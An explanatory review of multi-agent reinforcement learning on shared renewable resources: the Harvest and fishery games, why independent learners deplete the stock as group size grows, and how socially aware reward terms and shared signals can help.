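# Socially aware rewards for preventing resource depletion in decentralized multi-agent reinforcement learning

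## Shared resources, learning agents and the Harvest game

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts over time towards the actions that earned more. When the agents draw on one renewable resource and each earns reward only for what it takes, they often take so much that the resource stops renewing itself. Socially aware rewards are meant to prevent this by making an agent's reward also reflect how its actions affect the others. This is hardest in decentralized settings, where each agent learns separately, sees only part of the environment and does not see what the others earn. People who share fisheries, pastures and water have long faced the same problem, and many of the proposed remedies come from research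 on them.

### Fish, boats and the tragedy of the commons

In a fishery, the fish in the water are the stock, and the new fish they produce are the flow. Boats that take no more than the flow can fish indefinitely. In an interview with UN News (2025), Manuel Barange of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) used a bank account to describe overfishing: "we are extracting more than the interest the bank gives us." The FAO's latest figures, reported in Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026), show that 37.6% of fish stocks are overfished. An overfished stock may still recover if boats catch less. Depletion is worse because the stock falls too low to regrow.

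Fisheries, forests, lakes and groundwater basins are common-pool resources. In her Nobel lecture in economics, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) defines these as resources where it is difficult to keep people out and whatever one user takes is gone for everyone else.

Suppose five boats share a bay, and one of them could catch an extra fish today, worth 1 to that boat. If it does, that fish can't breed, and the bay will yield 2 fewer fish later. This loss falls evenly on the five boats, at 0.4 each. The boat gains 1 and loses 0.4, so it takes the fish. The other four boats lose 1.6 between them, which is an externality, an effect on others that the boat's own earnings don't include. Every boat has the same incentive, and if all five take an extra fish, each gains 1 and loses 2.

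Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, state that users of a shared resource keep taking as long as their own share of the damage is smaller than their gain from one more unit. A user who foresees the depletion cannot prevent it alone, because the others keep harvesting. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this outcome famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons, and concluded that only rules from an outside authority could prevent it.

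Ostrom and her collaborators checked that conclusion against real cases, screening more than 500 case studies and extracting comparable data on 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Of the fishing groups, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how, and 11 had no organisation at all. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. The self-organised systems all had rules on who could use the resource and how to divide the flow, and their users watched one another and punished rule-breakers locally. Because the cases came from studies that other scholars had chosen to write, the counts show that self-government is possible but are weaker evidence of how common it is. The pessimistic prediction held up fairly well where users did not know one another and could not communicate.

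Laboratory games make it easier to separate the effects of communication and fines. Janssen and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, had groups of five people move figures around a 29 by 29 grid to collect tokens worth two cents each. Tokens grew back faster where more of them remained. A group started with 210 tokens and, with good timing, could have collected about 665 in a four-minute period. Groups that could neither talk nor fine one another emptied the grid in about 90 seconds. In the statistical analysis, a text chat before the period raised the harvest by about 92 tokens, against a baseline of about 298. Without chat, the option to pay one token to take two from somebody else raised it by about 4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers' explanation is that someone who is only fined cannot tell whether they collected too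 fast, in the wrong place or too much.

Janssen (2013), in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, repeated the game but let some groups see only six cells in any direction. At first these groups did slightly better, perhaps because people took longer to notice and copy somebody who was harvesting fast. That difference was weak (p = 0.08, with 23 groups in the whole experiment). Later, when Janssen took the chat away from groups that had begun with it, those with the restricted view let the resource fall further than those who could see everything.

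### Agents that learn

Perolat and colleagues modelled their simulation closely on these laboratory games, but their agents cannot bargain, build a consensus or appeal to an official.

At each time step, an agent receives an observation, which is the part of the environment it can see. It then picks an action, such as moving forward or turning left, and gets a reward. The environment reward comes from the task itself, for example 1 for each apple eaten. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action for every observation. An episode is one run of the game from start to reset, and an agent's return is the sum of its rewards over the episode.

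The standard model for several agents is the partially observable Markov game. It consists of a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions for each of $N$ agents, and three functions. The observation function determines what agent $i$ sees in state $s$, written $o^i = O(s,i)$. The transition function $\mathcal{T}$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all agents' actions. The reward function $r^i$ gives agent $i$'s reward, which may also depend on all agents' actions. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions.

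Agent $i$ tries to maximise its expected discounted return,

$$V^i = \mathbb{E}\left[r^i_0 + \gamma\, r^i_1 + \gamma^2 r^i_2 + \dots\right],$$

where $r^i_t$ is its reward at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over chance events and the agents' random choices of action, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Every agent's actions can affect these rewards, but the sum counts only agent $i$'s own, and the externality is whatever this leaves out. Discounting adds a difficulty of its own. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the default in Perolat and colleagues' experiments, an apple 100 steps away counts for 0.37 of an apple now, and one 500 steps away for less than 0.01. A slow collapse therefore barely registers at the moment when an agent takes one apple too many. Even if it did, the agent would face the problem of credit assignment: working out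 which earlier action caused a later reward or loss.

An independent learner trains its own policy on its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This is simple and needs no shared information, but the other agents are learning too, so the environment keeps changing in ways the learner cannot account for. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) lists this non-stationarity among the field's basic difficulties. In the fully decentralized case, each agent also has its own neural network (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, *Beyond the Matrix*, 2024). Some experiments let agents share part or all of a network, which makes it harder to interpret the results as the behaviour of separate individuals.

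### When a game is a social dilemma

A sequential social dilemma is a game played over many steps in which selfish policies pay the individual but leave the group worse off. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turn this into a test, and newer benchmark suites such as *SocialJax* (2025) still use it. They divide policies into cooperating and defecting ones, and write $R_c(\ell)$ and $R_d(\ell)$ for the average payoff of cooperators and defectors when $\ell$ players cooperate. The game is a sequential social dilemma if

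- $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$: all players cooperating is better than all defecting;
- $R_c(N) > R_c(0)$: cooperating with cooperators is better than being exploited by defectors;
- at least one temptation to defect exists. Under *fear*, $R_d(i) > R_c(i)$ when $i$ is small, so defecting is safer when few others cooperate. Under *greed*, $R_d(i) > R_c(i)$ when $i$ is large, so defecting pays best when most others cooperate.

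The notation is slightly imprecise. $R_c(0)$ and the two temptations make sense only if the number in brackets counts the *other* players who cooperate, since nobody can earn a cooperator's payoff in a group with no cooperators.

A Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling, draws these payoffs as two curves. The horizontal axis is the number of other players who cooperate. One curve gives the payoff from cooperating as well, and the other the payoff from defecting. If each boat in the bay earns 10 when all five show restraint, the points on the diagram are these:

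| Other boats showing restraint | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from restraint | 8.4 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| Payoff from the extra fish | 9.0 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 10.6 |

The gap between the curves at any point on the axis is the individual's incentive. Here, taking the extra fish gives a boat 0.6 more whatever the others do, so both fear and greed are present and all five boats end up taking it. This leaves the group worse off, because each boat gets 10.0 when all show restraint (the right end of the restraint curve) but 9.0 when none do (the left end of the other curve). Both curves slope upward because each boat's restraint benefits the rest.

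Nobody can calculate such curves for a game with thousands of possible situations, so researchers estimate them by training agents. For the Harvest game, Hughes and colleagues produced cooperators by blocking some agents from gathering apples in sparse areas, and the resulting payoffs met the conditions above. Cooperation in that diagram therefore means leaving sparse areas alone, a definition the experimenters chose. They also call a dilemma intertemporal when defection is the best choice over a short enough horizon, as it is in Harvest.

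### The rules of Harvest

Harvest takes place on a two-dimensional grid with patches of apples. An agent that steps onto an apple eats it and earns 1. In the version of Hughes and colleagues there are five agents, each sees a window of 15 by 15 cells, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the map resets. An empty cell where an apple can grow gets a new one with a probability that depends on how many apples hang within two steps of it, counting horizontal and vertical steps:

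| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing nearby changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

The uneaten apples are the stock, and their regrowth is the flow. Thinning a dense patch does little to slow regrowth, since cells with three neighbouring apples refill as fast as cells with six. But a cell with only one neighbouring apple takes ten times as long to refill as a cell with three, and an isolated patch that loses its last apple stays bare until the episode ends. Some apples also link patches, allowing one patch to reseed another that has been emptied. To harvest sustainably, agents have to take apples from dense areas and leave both the last few in a patch and those that link patches.

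Agents can also act against one another. In the original game, by Perolat and colleagues, an agent can fire a time-out beam that removes whoever it hits for 25 steps. The beam doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but the target misses apples it could have eaten and the user spends time aiming. Hughes and colleagues replaced this with a fining beam, which subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's when it hits. With the time-out beam, a recovery in the apple stock doesn't necessarily show that agents have learned restraint, because the stock can also recover while harvesters are off the map. Fines change only the harvesters' incentives and leave them on the map, but each hit lowers the group's total reward by 51.

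Apple counts from the two versions are not comparable either. In the original, regrowth probabilities run up to 0.1, an agent sees 20 cells ahead and 10 to each side, and some experiments use twelve agents. New variants are still appearing. *Gossip Agents* (2026) studies reputation in a variant that keeps the time-out beam and a restricted view. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) has language-model agents play a variant in which apples of different colours give different, hidden rewards and an agent that is hit loses 12 steps.

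Many of the same methods are also tested on a companion game, Cleanup. Its apples grow in a field, but their growth slows as waste steadily builds up in a separate river or aquifer, and stops once the waste passes a threshold. Each episode starts just past that threshold, so some agent has to leave the field to clean, and it cannot eat while cleaning. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) classes Cleanup as a public goods game and Harvest as a common-pool resource game. Cleanup tests whether agents will contribute work that benefits everyone, and *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) also uses it this way. Eating apples in Cleanup does not slow the growth of new ones, so agents have no reason to hold back, and success in the game does not show that a method prevents depletion.

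### Four measures of a group

A single agent's return is a poor guide to the state of the group, because one agent may earn a high return while the shared stock collapses. Perolat and colleagues therefore introduced four measures for an episode of $T$ steps. Here $r^i_t$ is agent $i$'s environment reward at step $t$, and $R^i = \sum_t r^i_t$ is its return.

Collective return is the sum of all agents' environment rewards,

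$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i\right].$$

The published formula also divides by $T$, which turns the total into reward per step. In the fining version, this total includes the fines, so it can fall while the harvest rises. Hughes and colleagues separately plot the number of apples eaten.

Equality builds on the Gini coefficient, a standard index of income inequality:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i<j} |R^i - R^j|}{N \sum_{k} R^k},$$

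where the upper sum takes each pair of agents once. Equality is 1 when all returns are the same. If one agent out of five eats everything, it is 0.2. Five agents that starve equally on a handful of apples score 1, so the figure means little without the collective return beside it. Heavy fines can also make returns negative, and then $E$ no longer has to lie between 0 and 1.

Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards:

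$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t^i\right], \qquad t^i = \mathbb{E}\left[t \mid r^i_t > 0\right].$$

Agents that eat steadily through a 1,000-step episode score about 500, while agents that eat steadily but exhaust the map by step 200 score about 100. The measure depends directly on when agents harvest and only indirectly on how much stock remains, so a group that waited and then stripped every tree in the last hundred steps would score very well.

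Peace applies to the version with the time-out beam. It is the average number of agents in play,

$$P = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[NT - \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(o^i_t)\right],$$

where $I(o^i_t)$ is 1 if agent $i$ is in time-out at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. With no hits at all, $P$ equals $N$. High sustainability together with low peace suggests that agents protected the apples by removing one another.

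### Adding a social term

Most socially aware rewards share one form, which Du and colleagues write as the sum of an extrinsic and an intrinsic reward. In plainer terms, an agent learns from its environment reward plus a social term:

$$u^i_t = r^i_t + f^i_t.$$

$r^i_t$ is the task reward, $f^i_t$ is the social term, which depends on other agents, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of $u^i_t$. The four group measures still use only $r^i_t$. In the bay example, a social term of −1.6 for the extra fish would exactly cancel the externality. The boat's total reward for catching it would then be 1 − 0.4 − 1.6 = −1, so it would leave the fish in the water.

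However, methods differ in what an agent must know to supply the 1.6. With reward access, an agent receives the other agents' rewards during training. The penalty for unequal rewards in Hughes and colleagues' experiments uses reward access, since each agent observes a smoothed record of every other agent's rewards. With behaviour access, an agent sees what others observe or do during training, but not their rewards. With own-history access, an agent has only its own observations, actions and rewards, and must estimate from these any harm it does to the others.

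## How self-interested learners exhaust a shared resource

Each boat in the bay took the extra fish because it bore only a fifth of the loss. A boat alone in the bay would have left the fish in the water because it would have borne the whole loss. The number of users therefore matters as much as the damage each one does.

### An apple that costs three

Suppose that eating a particular apple pays the taker 1 and destroys 3 future apples, which the $n$ agents in the group would have shared equally. The taker loses its own share of the 3, so its net gain is

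$$1 - \frac{3}{n}.$$

The group gains 1 and loses 3, however many agents it has.

| Agents in the group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taker's net gain | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.4 | +0.57 | +0.75 |
| Group's net gain | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

With two agents, the taker loses half an apple overall, so even a purely selfish agent would leave the apple alone if it knew this. With seven agents, the taker gains 0.57 apples overall. More generally, if taking an apple deprives the group of $c$ future apples, a selfish agent benefits from taking it whenever the number of agents $n$ is larger than $c$.

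Harvest is more complicated than this example, which leaves out discounting and fixes the loss from eating an apple at 3. In Harvest, that loss ranges from almost nothing in a thick patch to all future growth when the apple is the last one in an isolated patch. The example also holds only if an apple that one agent spares stays on the tree. If a neighbour eats it a moment later, sparing it has preserved nothing. The agents don't know any of these numbers at the start, and have to learn them from their own rewards while everyone else is learning too.

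### Twelve learners in one orchard

Perolat and colleagues first trained a single agent on a small map. It learned to harvest apples efficiently and sustainably, and its policy was close to optimal. The learning algorithm can therefore produce restraint, at least on a small map where the agent that leaves apples unpicked gets all the future ones.

The main experiments used groups of up to twelve agents on a larger, open map. One agent could not strip this map alone, but several together easily could. Each agent learned separately by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the discounted return that will follow each possible action. After taking action $a$ on observation $o$, the agent moves its estimate $Q(o,a)$ towards

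$$r + \gamma \max_b Q(o', b),$$

which is the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action $b$ at the next observation $o'$. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. An eaten apple raises $r$ immediately. Damage to the stock can enter only through $Q(o', b)$, and only once the network has learned that sparse surroundings are worth less.

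Training went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naïvety, tragedy and maturity. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the stock stayed healthy. The agents at first wandered at random and ate whatever they ran into, and the group's harvest was already close to its peak. They gradually learned to head for dense patches and to stop firing the time-out beam, which brought them no benefit they could detect.

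Around episode 900, the agents had all become so good at harvesting that the apples no longer had time to grow back. At the worst point, the map was bare about halfway through each episode, and the group collected less than half as many apples as when the agents moved at random.

The harvest and sustainability began to recover around episode 1,500, and the harvest eventually rose slightly above its starting level. Peace fell steadily over the same period because the agents had gone back to using the beam.

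The reliability of these turning points is hard to judge. A peer reviewer asked Perolat and colleagues how many runs their training curves averaged, but the published caption does not include the number. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced both the collapse and the recovery with deep Q-learning, though only in a single run, in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*

Caftory and colleagues had a different result with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that learns only from recent experience and limits how far each update can change the policy. Their PPO agents collapsed and never recovered, even with long training and a range of settings. They suggest that once every agent is greedy, the recent experience contains only depleted maps, so the agents have no examples of a healthy stock to learn from. Deep Q-learning also reuses older experience,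 which may be why its agents recovered.

The collapse has appeared with several algorithms. Hughes and colleagues trained five selfish agents with a third method, the actor-critic algorithm A3C, and these also failed in Harvest. In the open orchard of *SocialJax*, selfish PPO agents earned a return of 67 and left about 0.9 apples on the map. When every agent instead received the group's total reward, the return was 420 and about 23.7 apples remained, so the selfish agents were missing most of what the orchard could supply. The problem also occurs with larger networks, since every team of recent language models in *OpenSocialJax* eventually exhausted its orchard.

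### Recovery without restraint

The recovery in Perolat and colleagues' experiment came mostly from agents hitting rivals with the beam, rather than from learning to leave apples on the trees. When apples were very scarce, agents discovered that hitting a rival left more for themselves. They then began to do this when apples were less scarce, and later when there were plenty.

For example, if every agent has one 25-step time-out every 100 steps, twelve agents put about as much pressure on the apples as nine would. The stock can then recover without any agent choosing to harvest less.

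Perolat and colleagues also ran the experiment with the beam disabled. Sustainability was considerably lower, and the agents often emptied the map before the episode ended. If they had learned to spare the last apples in a patch, removing the beam should have made much less difference.

A Schelling diagram of late training, after 3,000 episodes, shows why the shooting continued. Agents that used the beam got higher returns than agents that did not, whatever the others did. The equilibrium, where no agent could gain by changing its policy alone, was for all twelve to shoot. However, the average return was highest when about seven of them did not shoot (the same peer reviewer read the peak as six), so selfish learning had replaced overharvesting with excessive fighting.

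In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents had a working beam. It took over a small territory, drove the others out and generally kept a healthy stock inside. The other eleven depleted most of the rest of the map and earned less than the agent with the beam. Exclusion moves the owner to the first column of the worked example's table, where it bears the whole loss from taking an apple too early and so gains by leaving it. Perolat and colleagues note that fishers have also divided real fisheries into territories.

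Which agents benefit depends partly on the layout of the map. With all twelve agents armed again, Perolat and colleagues compared four maps divided into regions. Returns were more unequal where walls left each region a single entrance, which one agent could guard, than where there were several entrances or no walls. On a single-entrance map with equally rich regions, the first agent to learn to keep others out lost its lead over time. Where one region had denser and therefore faster-growing apples, the others never caught up. High sustainability on such a map can mean that one agent is preserving a private supply while the others get little.

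### Why larger groups collapse

The table predicts that small groups can sustain a resource without any social term, and the results in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) fit this prediction. They trained independent PPO agents on a version of Commons Harvest with four large and two small apple patches, using five random seeds. They started with one agent and added others one at a time up to seven, training for 9,000 episodes at each group size.

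Groups of two, three and four agents sustained the apples with all five random seeds. Groups of five, six and seven quickly ate all the apples, so none could regrow. Willis and colleagues explain this in the same way as the worked example does. Once there are five agents, each bears a small enough share of the loss it causes that it benefits from over-harvesting.

The researchers do not report adjusting apple growth to the number of agents, so a larger group also meant more harvesters per apple. More harvesters could empty a patch sooner even if the incentives stayed the same. The results therefore don't establish that picking one apple prevents between four and five future apples from growing. Crowding did not make the collapse inevitable, though, because seven agents later sustained the same orchard when they exchanged part of their rewards.

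In a separate test, Willis and colleagues took agents that had already learned to manage the orchard alone and trained them further in a full group, without any exchange of rewards. The agents still did not settle on cooperation, so not knowing how apples grow doesn't explain the failure either.

A simulated fishery gives better evidence on crowding. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, increased the stock in proportion to the number of agents, up to 64. Each agent chose how much effort to put into fishing and knew only its own previous effort and reward. Let $S$ be the level at which the stock settles when nobody fishes. If all $n$ agents fish at full effort, they remove a fraction $n/2S$ of the stock at each step. When the stock is small, what is left then grows by a factor of $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the growth rate. The fish therefore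 survive full effort only if

$$\left(1 - \frac{n}{2S}\right)e^{r} > 1.$$

With $r = 1$, as in the experiments, this requires $S$ to be above about $0.79n$. Below that level the agents have to hold back.

Larger groups needed more fish per agent to begin to succeed. Groups of 32 and 64 agents avoided depletion only where fishing at full effort would have been harmless, unless the researchers gave them a shared repeating signal that they could use to take turns.

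Danassis and colleagues blame non-stationarity and the difficulty of discovering joint restraint by chance when all the agents explore at once. Each agent's share of the damage also shrinks as the group grows. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, but it does show that crowding is not the only problem.

A similar pattern appears in theory that involves no learning. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) shows that a resource's equilibrium level falls as more populations draw on it, although the resource does not always run out.

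There is less agreement about whether an agent gains by defecting when everyone else cooperates. In Willis and colleagues' Schelling diagram for seven agents, a defector always earned more than a cooperator would have in its place. In the *SocialJax* diagram for its open orchard, however, an agent did better by cooperating if all the others did. No agent in a fully cooperative group would then have a selfish reason to defect, but a single defector severely reduced everyone else's returns, typically by eating the last apple in a patch. Each diagram compares only two types of trained policy, so the disagreement may come as much from how those agents had learned to play as from the game.

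### The gain comes now and the loss comes later

The worked example counted an apple lost later as if it were lost today. If the three apples would have appeared $d$ steps later, a discounting agent sees a net gain of

$$1 - \frac{3\gamma^{d}}{n}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a delay of 100 steps, the three apples have a discounted value of only 1.1. With two agents, this changes the taker's net result from −0.5 to +0.45, so a pair that would spare the apple without discounting takes it. A lone agent would still spare the apple, but would gain only 0.1 by doing so.

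More patience helps small groups but cannot solve the problem in large ones. Even without discounting, an agent in a group of seven gains 0.57 by taking the apple. *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020) finds a similar limit in a theoretical model where collapse threatens the whole group. Greater concern for the future can make cooperation each actor's best choice if the collapse is severe and distant enough, but under other conditions even strong concern is not enough.

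A learning agent also has to discover that the loss exists, and Harvest makes this hard because regrowth is random. If an agent eats one of the two apples near an empty cell, the cell's chance of regrowing an apple falls from 0.02 to 0.005 per step. If nothing else nearby changes, the cell still has a 39% chance of filling within 100 steps. Had the agent left the apple alone, the cell would still have had a 13% chance of staying empty over the same period. The agent can therefore learn little from any single outcome about whether eating the apple was a mistake. By the time the result appears, this agent and others have taken many other actions, and the empty cell may be out of sight.

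The reward for eating, by contrast, is always 1 and arrives on the same step. An agent can therefore learn that eating is good from a few apples, but it needs many episodes to learn that eating the wrong one is bad. Hughes and colleagues describe learning to link actions to distant consequences as "high-variance and error-prone", for animals as well as algorithms.

A social term can prevent much of this if the agent receives it close to when it over-harvests. Hughes and colleagues tested this timing with their penalty for unequal rewards. In Harvest, agents penalized for falling behind fined those who took too much, and the group ate more apples over the episode. When the researchers delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared.

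## What private observations and rewards hide

A penalty for over-harvesting must be the right size and arrive on time. In the bay, the right size was 1.6, the loss that one boat's extra fish causes the other four boats. A boat that observes only its own catch has no data on this loss.

### The missing gradient term

Many learning algorithms improve a policy by following a gradient. If $\theta^i$ stands for the adjustable numbers in agent $i$'s policy, the gradient $\nabla_{\theta^i} V^i$ gives the change in the agent's expected return for a small increase in each number. Let group welfare $W$ be the sum of all agents' expected returns. Its gradient with respect to agent $i$'s policy is

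$$\nabla_{\theta^i} W = \nabla_{\theta^i} V^i + \sum_{j \neq i} \nabla_{\theta^i} V^j.$$

This adds the agent's effect on its own return to its effects on everyone else's. An independent learner estimates only the effect on its own return, so its estimate omits the sum over the other agents.

In the bay, let $\theta$ be the probability that one boat takes the extra fish. Raising $\theta$ from 0 to 1 changes that boat's payoff by +0.6 and the other four boats' payoffs by −1.6 in total. The boat's own gradient is therefore 0.6, the missing term is −1.6, and the group's gradient is their sum, −1.0. Following its own gradient makes the boat take the extra fish more often, whereas following the group's gradient would make it do so less often. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) defines such a conflict as a negative inner product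 between the individual and collective gradients.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the independent learner's estimate as

$$\nabla_{\theta^i} V^i \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta^i} \log \pi^i(a^i_t \mid o^i_t)\; \hat{A}^i_t\right].$$

The factor with the logarithm is the change in $\theta^i$ that makes the chosen action $a^i_t$ more likely. The advantage $\hat{A}^i_t$ measures how much better the outcome was for agent $i$ than expected. Actions that turn out better than expected for the agent therefore become more likely.

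*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) derives the matching formula for agent $i$'s effect on another agent $j$. In the same notation, it is

$$\nabla_{\theta^i} V^j = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta^i} \log \pi^i(a^i_t \mid o^i_t)\; Q^j(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right],$$

where $Q^j(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ is agent $j$'s expected return after all agents take the actions $\mathbf{a}_t$ in state $s_t$. Agent $i$ can calculate the logarithm factor by itself, because it depends only on its own policy. What it lacks is $Q^j$, which depends on agent $j$'s rewards. With those rewards the calculation is simple: *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) estimates the welfare gradient by multiplying the same kind of factor by the sum of everyone's returns.

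More fishing trips make the boat's estimate of the 0.6 more precise, but even after a million trips, the −1.6 appears nowhere in its data. The boat would see the same data if an outsider compensated the other boats for every lost fish, in which case taking the fish would harm nobody. To tell these two cases apart, the boat needs either more information or an assumption, such as that every other boat loses as much as it does.

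Agents that learn separately can still improve the group's reward if they all receive the same reward. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, Peshkin and colleagues showed in 2000 that separate gradient steps are then equivalent to gradient ascent on the whole group's policy. This equivalence fails when each agent has a private reward.

### Other things an agent cannot see

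Even with the missing term, an agent in Harvest would often not know how much to take, because much of the stock is outside its view. In the partial-view tests in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent sees a window of 15 by 15 cells on a map of 16 by 38, at most 37% of it. An agent that sees a sparse patch cannot tell whether there are plenty of apples elsewhere, in which case it could let the patch recover, or whether these are the last apples on the map. Danassis and colleagues proved that, in their fishery model, a single owner seeking the largest total catch would alternate between full effort and none, and that working out the best effort requires knowing the stock.

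Two situations can also look the same but require different actions. In the original Harvest, agents see ahead and to each side but not behind. Suppose an agent is about to step onto an apple and sees no others. If there is another apple directly behind the agent, the two apples are two steps apart, which is close enough for the eaten one to grow back. If there isn't, the patch will stay bare until the episode ends. The agent's observation is the same in both cases, so without memory it has to treat them alike.

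*Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes this problem in a two-agent fishing game. When a fish swims out of an agent's view towards the other agent, the first agent sees empty water, just as it does after eating the fish, although the two outcomes have very different values for the pair. Algorithms that estimate the value of each observation failed to learn cooperative policies, probably because they gave both outcomes the same value. A simpler policy-gradient method succeeded by relying on the returns the agents actually received.

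The other agents also change as they learn. Suppose sparing an apple lets an agent collect two later, provided no neighbour eats it first. Early in training, the neighbours are slow to find apples and the spared apple survives with probability 0.9, so sparing it is worth 1.8 apples, ignoring discounting, compared with 1 for eating it now. Once the neighbours learn to find apples quickly, its survival probability falls to 0.3 and sparing it is worth only 0.6. The agent's earlier experience is now misleading, even though the rules of the game have not changed.

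A poor harvest may come from bad luck or from someone's overuse. An empty cell with two apples near it has a 13% chance of staying empty for 100 steps even if nobody touches the patch. If an agent returns after 100 steps to ten such cells in separate patches, there is a 76% chance that at least one is still empty through bad luck alone. But a cell may also be empty because another agent ate the new apple, and the returning agent cannot see which happened.

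Finally, agents may have no way to coordinate who harvests when. Suppose two agents stand beside a patch with two apples, and one apple must remain to sustain the patch. If the agents see the same thing and each independently eats with probability $p$, exactly one eats with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than one half. At $p = 0.5$, both eat and strip the patch a quarter of the time, and neither eats another quarter of the time. Fixed roles would avoid this, but one agent would always go without. If both agents could see a clock, they could take turns, with one eating at even steps and the other at odd steps.

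Finding such an arrangement by trial and error gets harder as groups grow. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyses a simple cooperative game in which each agent chooses between two actions. In this game, the probability that an estimated gradient step points in a direction that improves the reward falls exponentially with the number of agents. Equal returns also do not show that agents have learned to take turns. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports learners whose total rewards were fairly equal even though they had failed to coordinate.

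### Three levels of information

Methods for adding a social term differ in which of these gaps they can fill. The differences depend on what each agent receives during training:

| Level | What the agent receives in training | What it can do about the missing term |
|---|---|---|
| Reward access | Its own experience and the other agents' rewards | Estimate it directly |
| Behaviour access | Its own experience and what others observe or do, but not their rewards | Infer how its actions affect others from what happens to them |
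| Own-history access | Only its own observations, actions and rewards | Rely on an assumption about how its own losses relate to others' losses |

An agent can see other agents' rewards without seeing their behaviour. Kim and Sycara's agents share their rewards, but each learns from its own observations. Mohamed and colleagues do the reverse, giving each agent everyone's observations and actions but only its own reward. They argue that others' rewards are easy to supply in a simulation but rarely available outside one. Competing manufacturers of self-driving cars, for example, have no reason to share their cars' objectives with one another. In the fully decentralized training that *MARLEM* (2026) describes for local energy markets, each agent can access only its own history.

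These levels describe training. When an agent acts, its policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid o^i)$ takes only its own observation as input. Other agents' rewards can affect how training adjusts the policy, but they are never an input to it. A fleet of boats could therefore train in a simulator with everyone's rewards, then go to sea with each boat acting only on its own observations. If the boats kept learning at sea, they would still need one another's rewards.

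*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes this split between training and acting as the most common approach in cooperative multi-agent learning. The approach often uses a centralised critic, a network that predicts returns from all agents' observations and actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the critic may use this information because the agents don't need the critic when they act. Such a critic reduces the problem of other agents changing, since its input includes their actions. However, a critic that predicts only agent $i$'s return doesn't supply the missing term. "Decentralized" in a paper's title may refer only to how the agents act, so it doesn't establish which level of information they had in training.

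### A shared signal for taking turns

Danassis and colleagues tested how much agents gain from coordination alone, without changing any agent's reward. Each agent in their simulated fishery could observe its own history, and some groups could also observe an arbitrary shared signal.

At each step, every agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1. If the current stock is $s$, the unfished stock would settle at $S$, and the agents' total effort is $E$, they catch

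$$H = \frac{s}{2S}\,E,$$

up to the whole stock. The remaining fish, $x = s - H$, then grow to $x\,e^{r(1 - x/S)}$, where $r$ is the growth rate. Each agent's reward is its share of the catch, in proportion to its effort. An episode lasts 500 steps unless the stock runs out first.

Each agent had its own small neural network, trained with PPO. In the groups with a signal, the network also received the signal's current value. The signal counted repeatedly from 1 to the number of agents, starting at a random point in each episode. It had no built-in connection to the fish.

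The agents had a good clue to the stock, although the researchers describe it as hidden. Unless the group catches everything in one step, an agent's reward divided by its effort is $s/2S$, which gives the stock relative to its natural level. The agents' main difficulties were therefore coordination and the missing term.

Groups ranged from 2 to 64 agents. The table gives averages over eight training runs. Fish supply is the natural stock $S$ divided by the level above which the fish survive even if everyone fishes at full effort.

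| Agents | Fish supply | Steps fished without signal | Steps fished with signal | Total reward without signal | Total reward with signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 500 | 500 | 122 | 112 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 11 | 491 | 4.7 | 160 |
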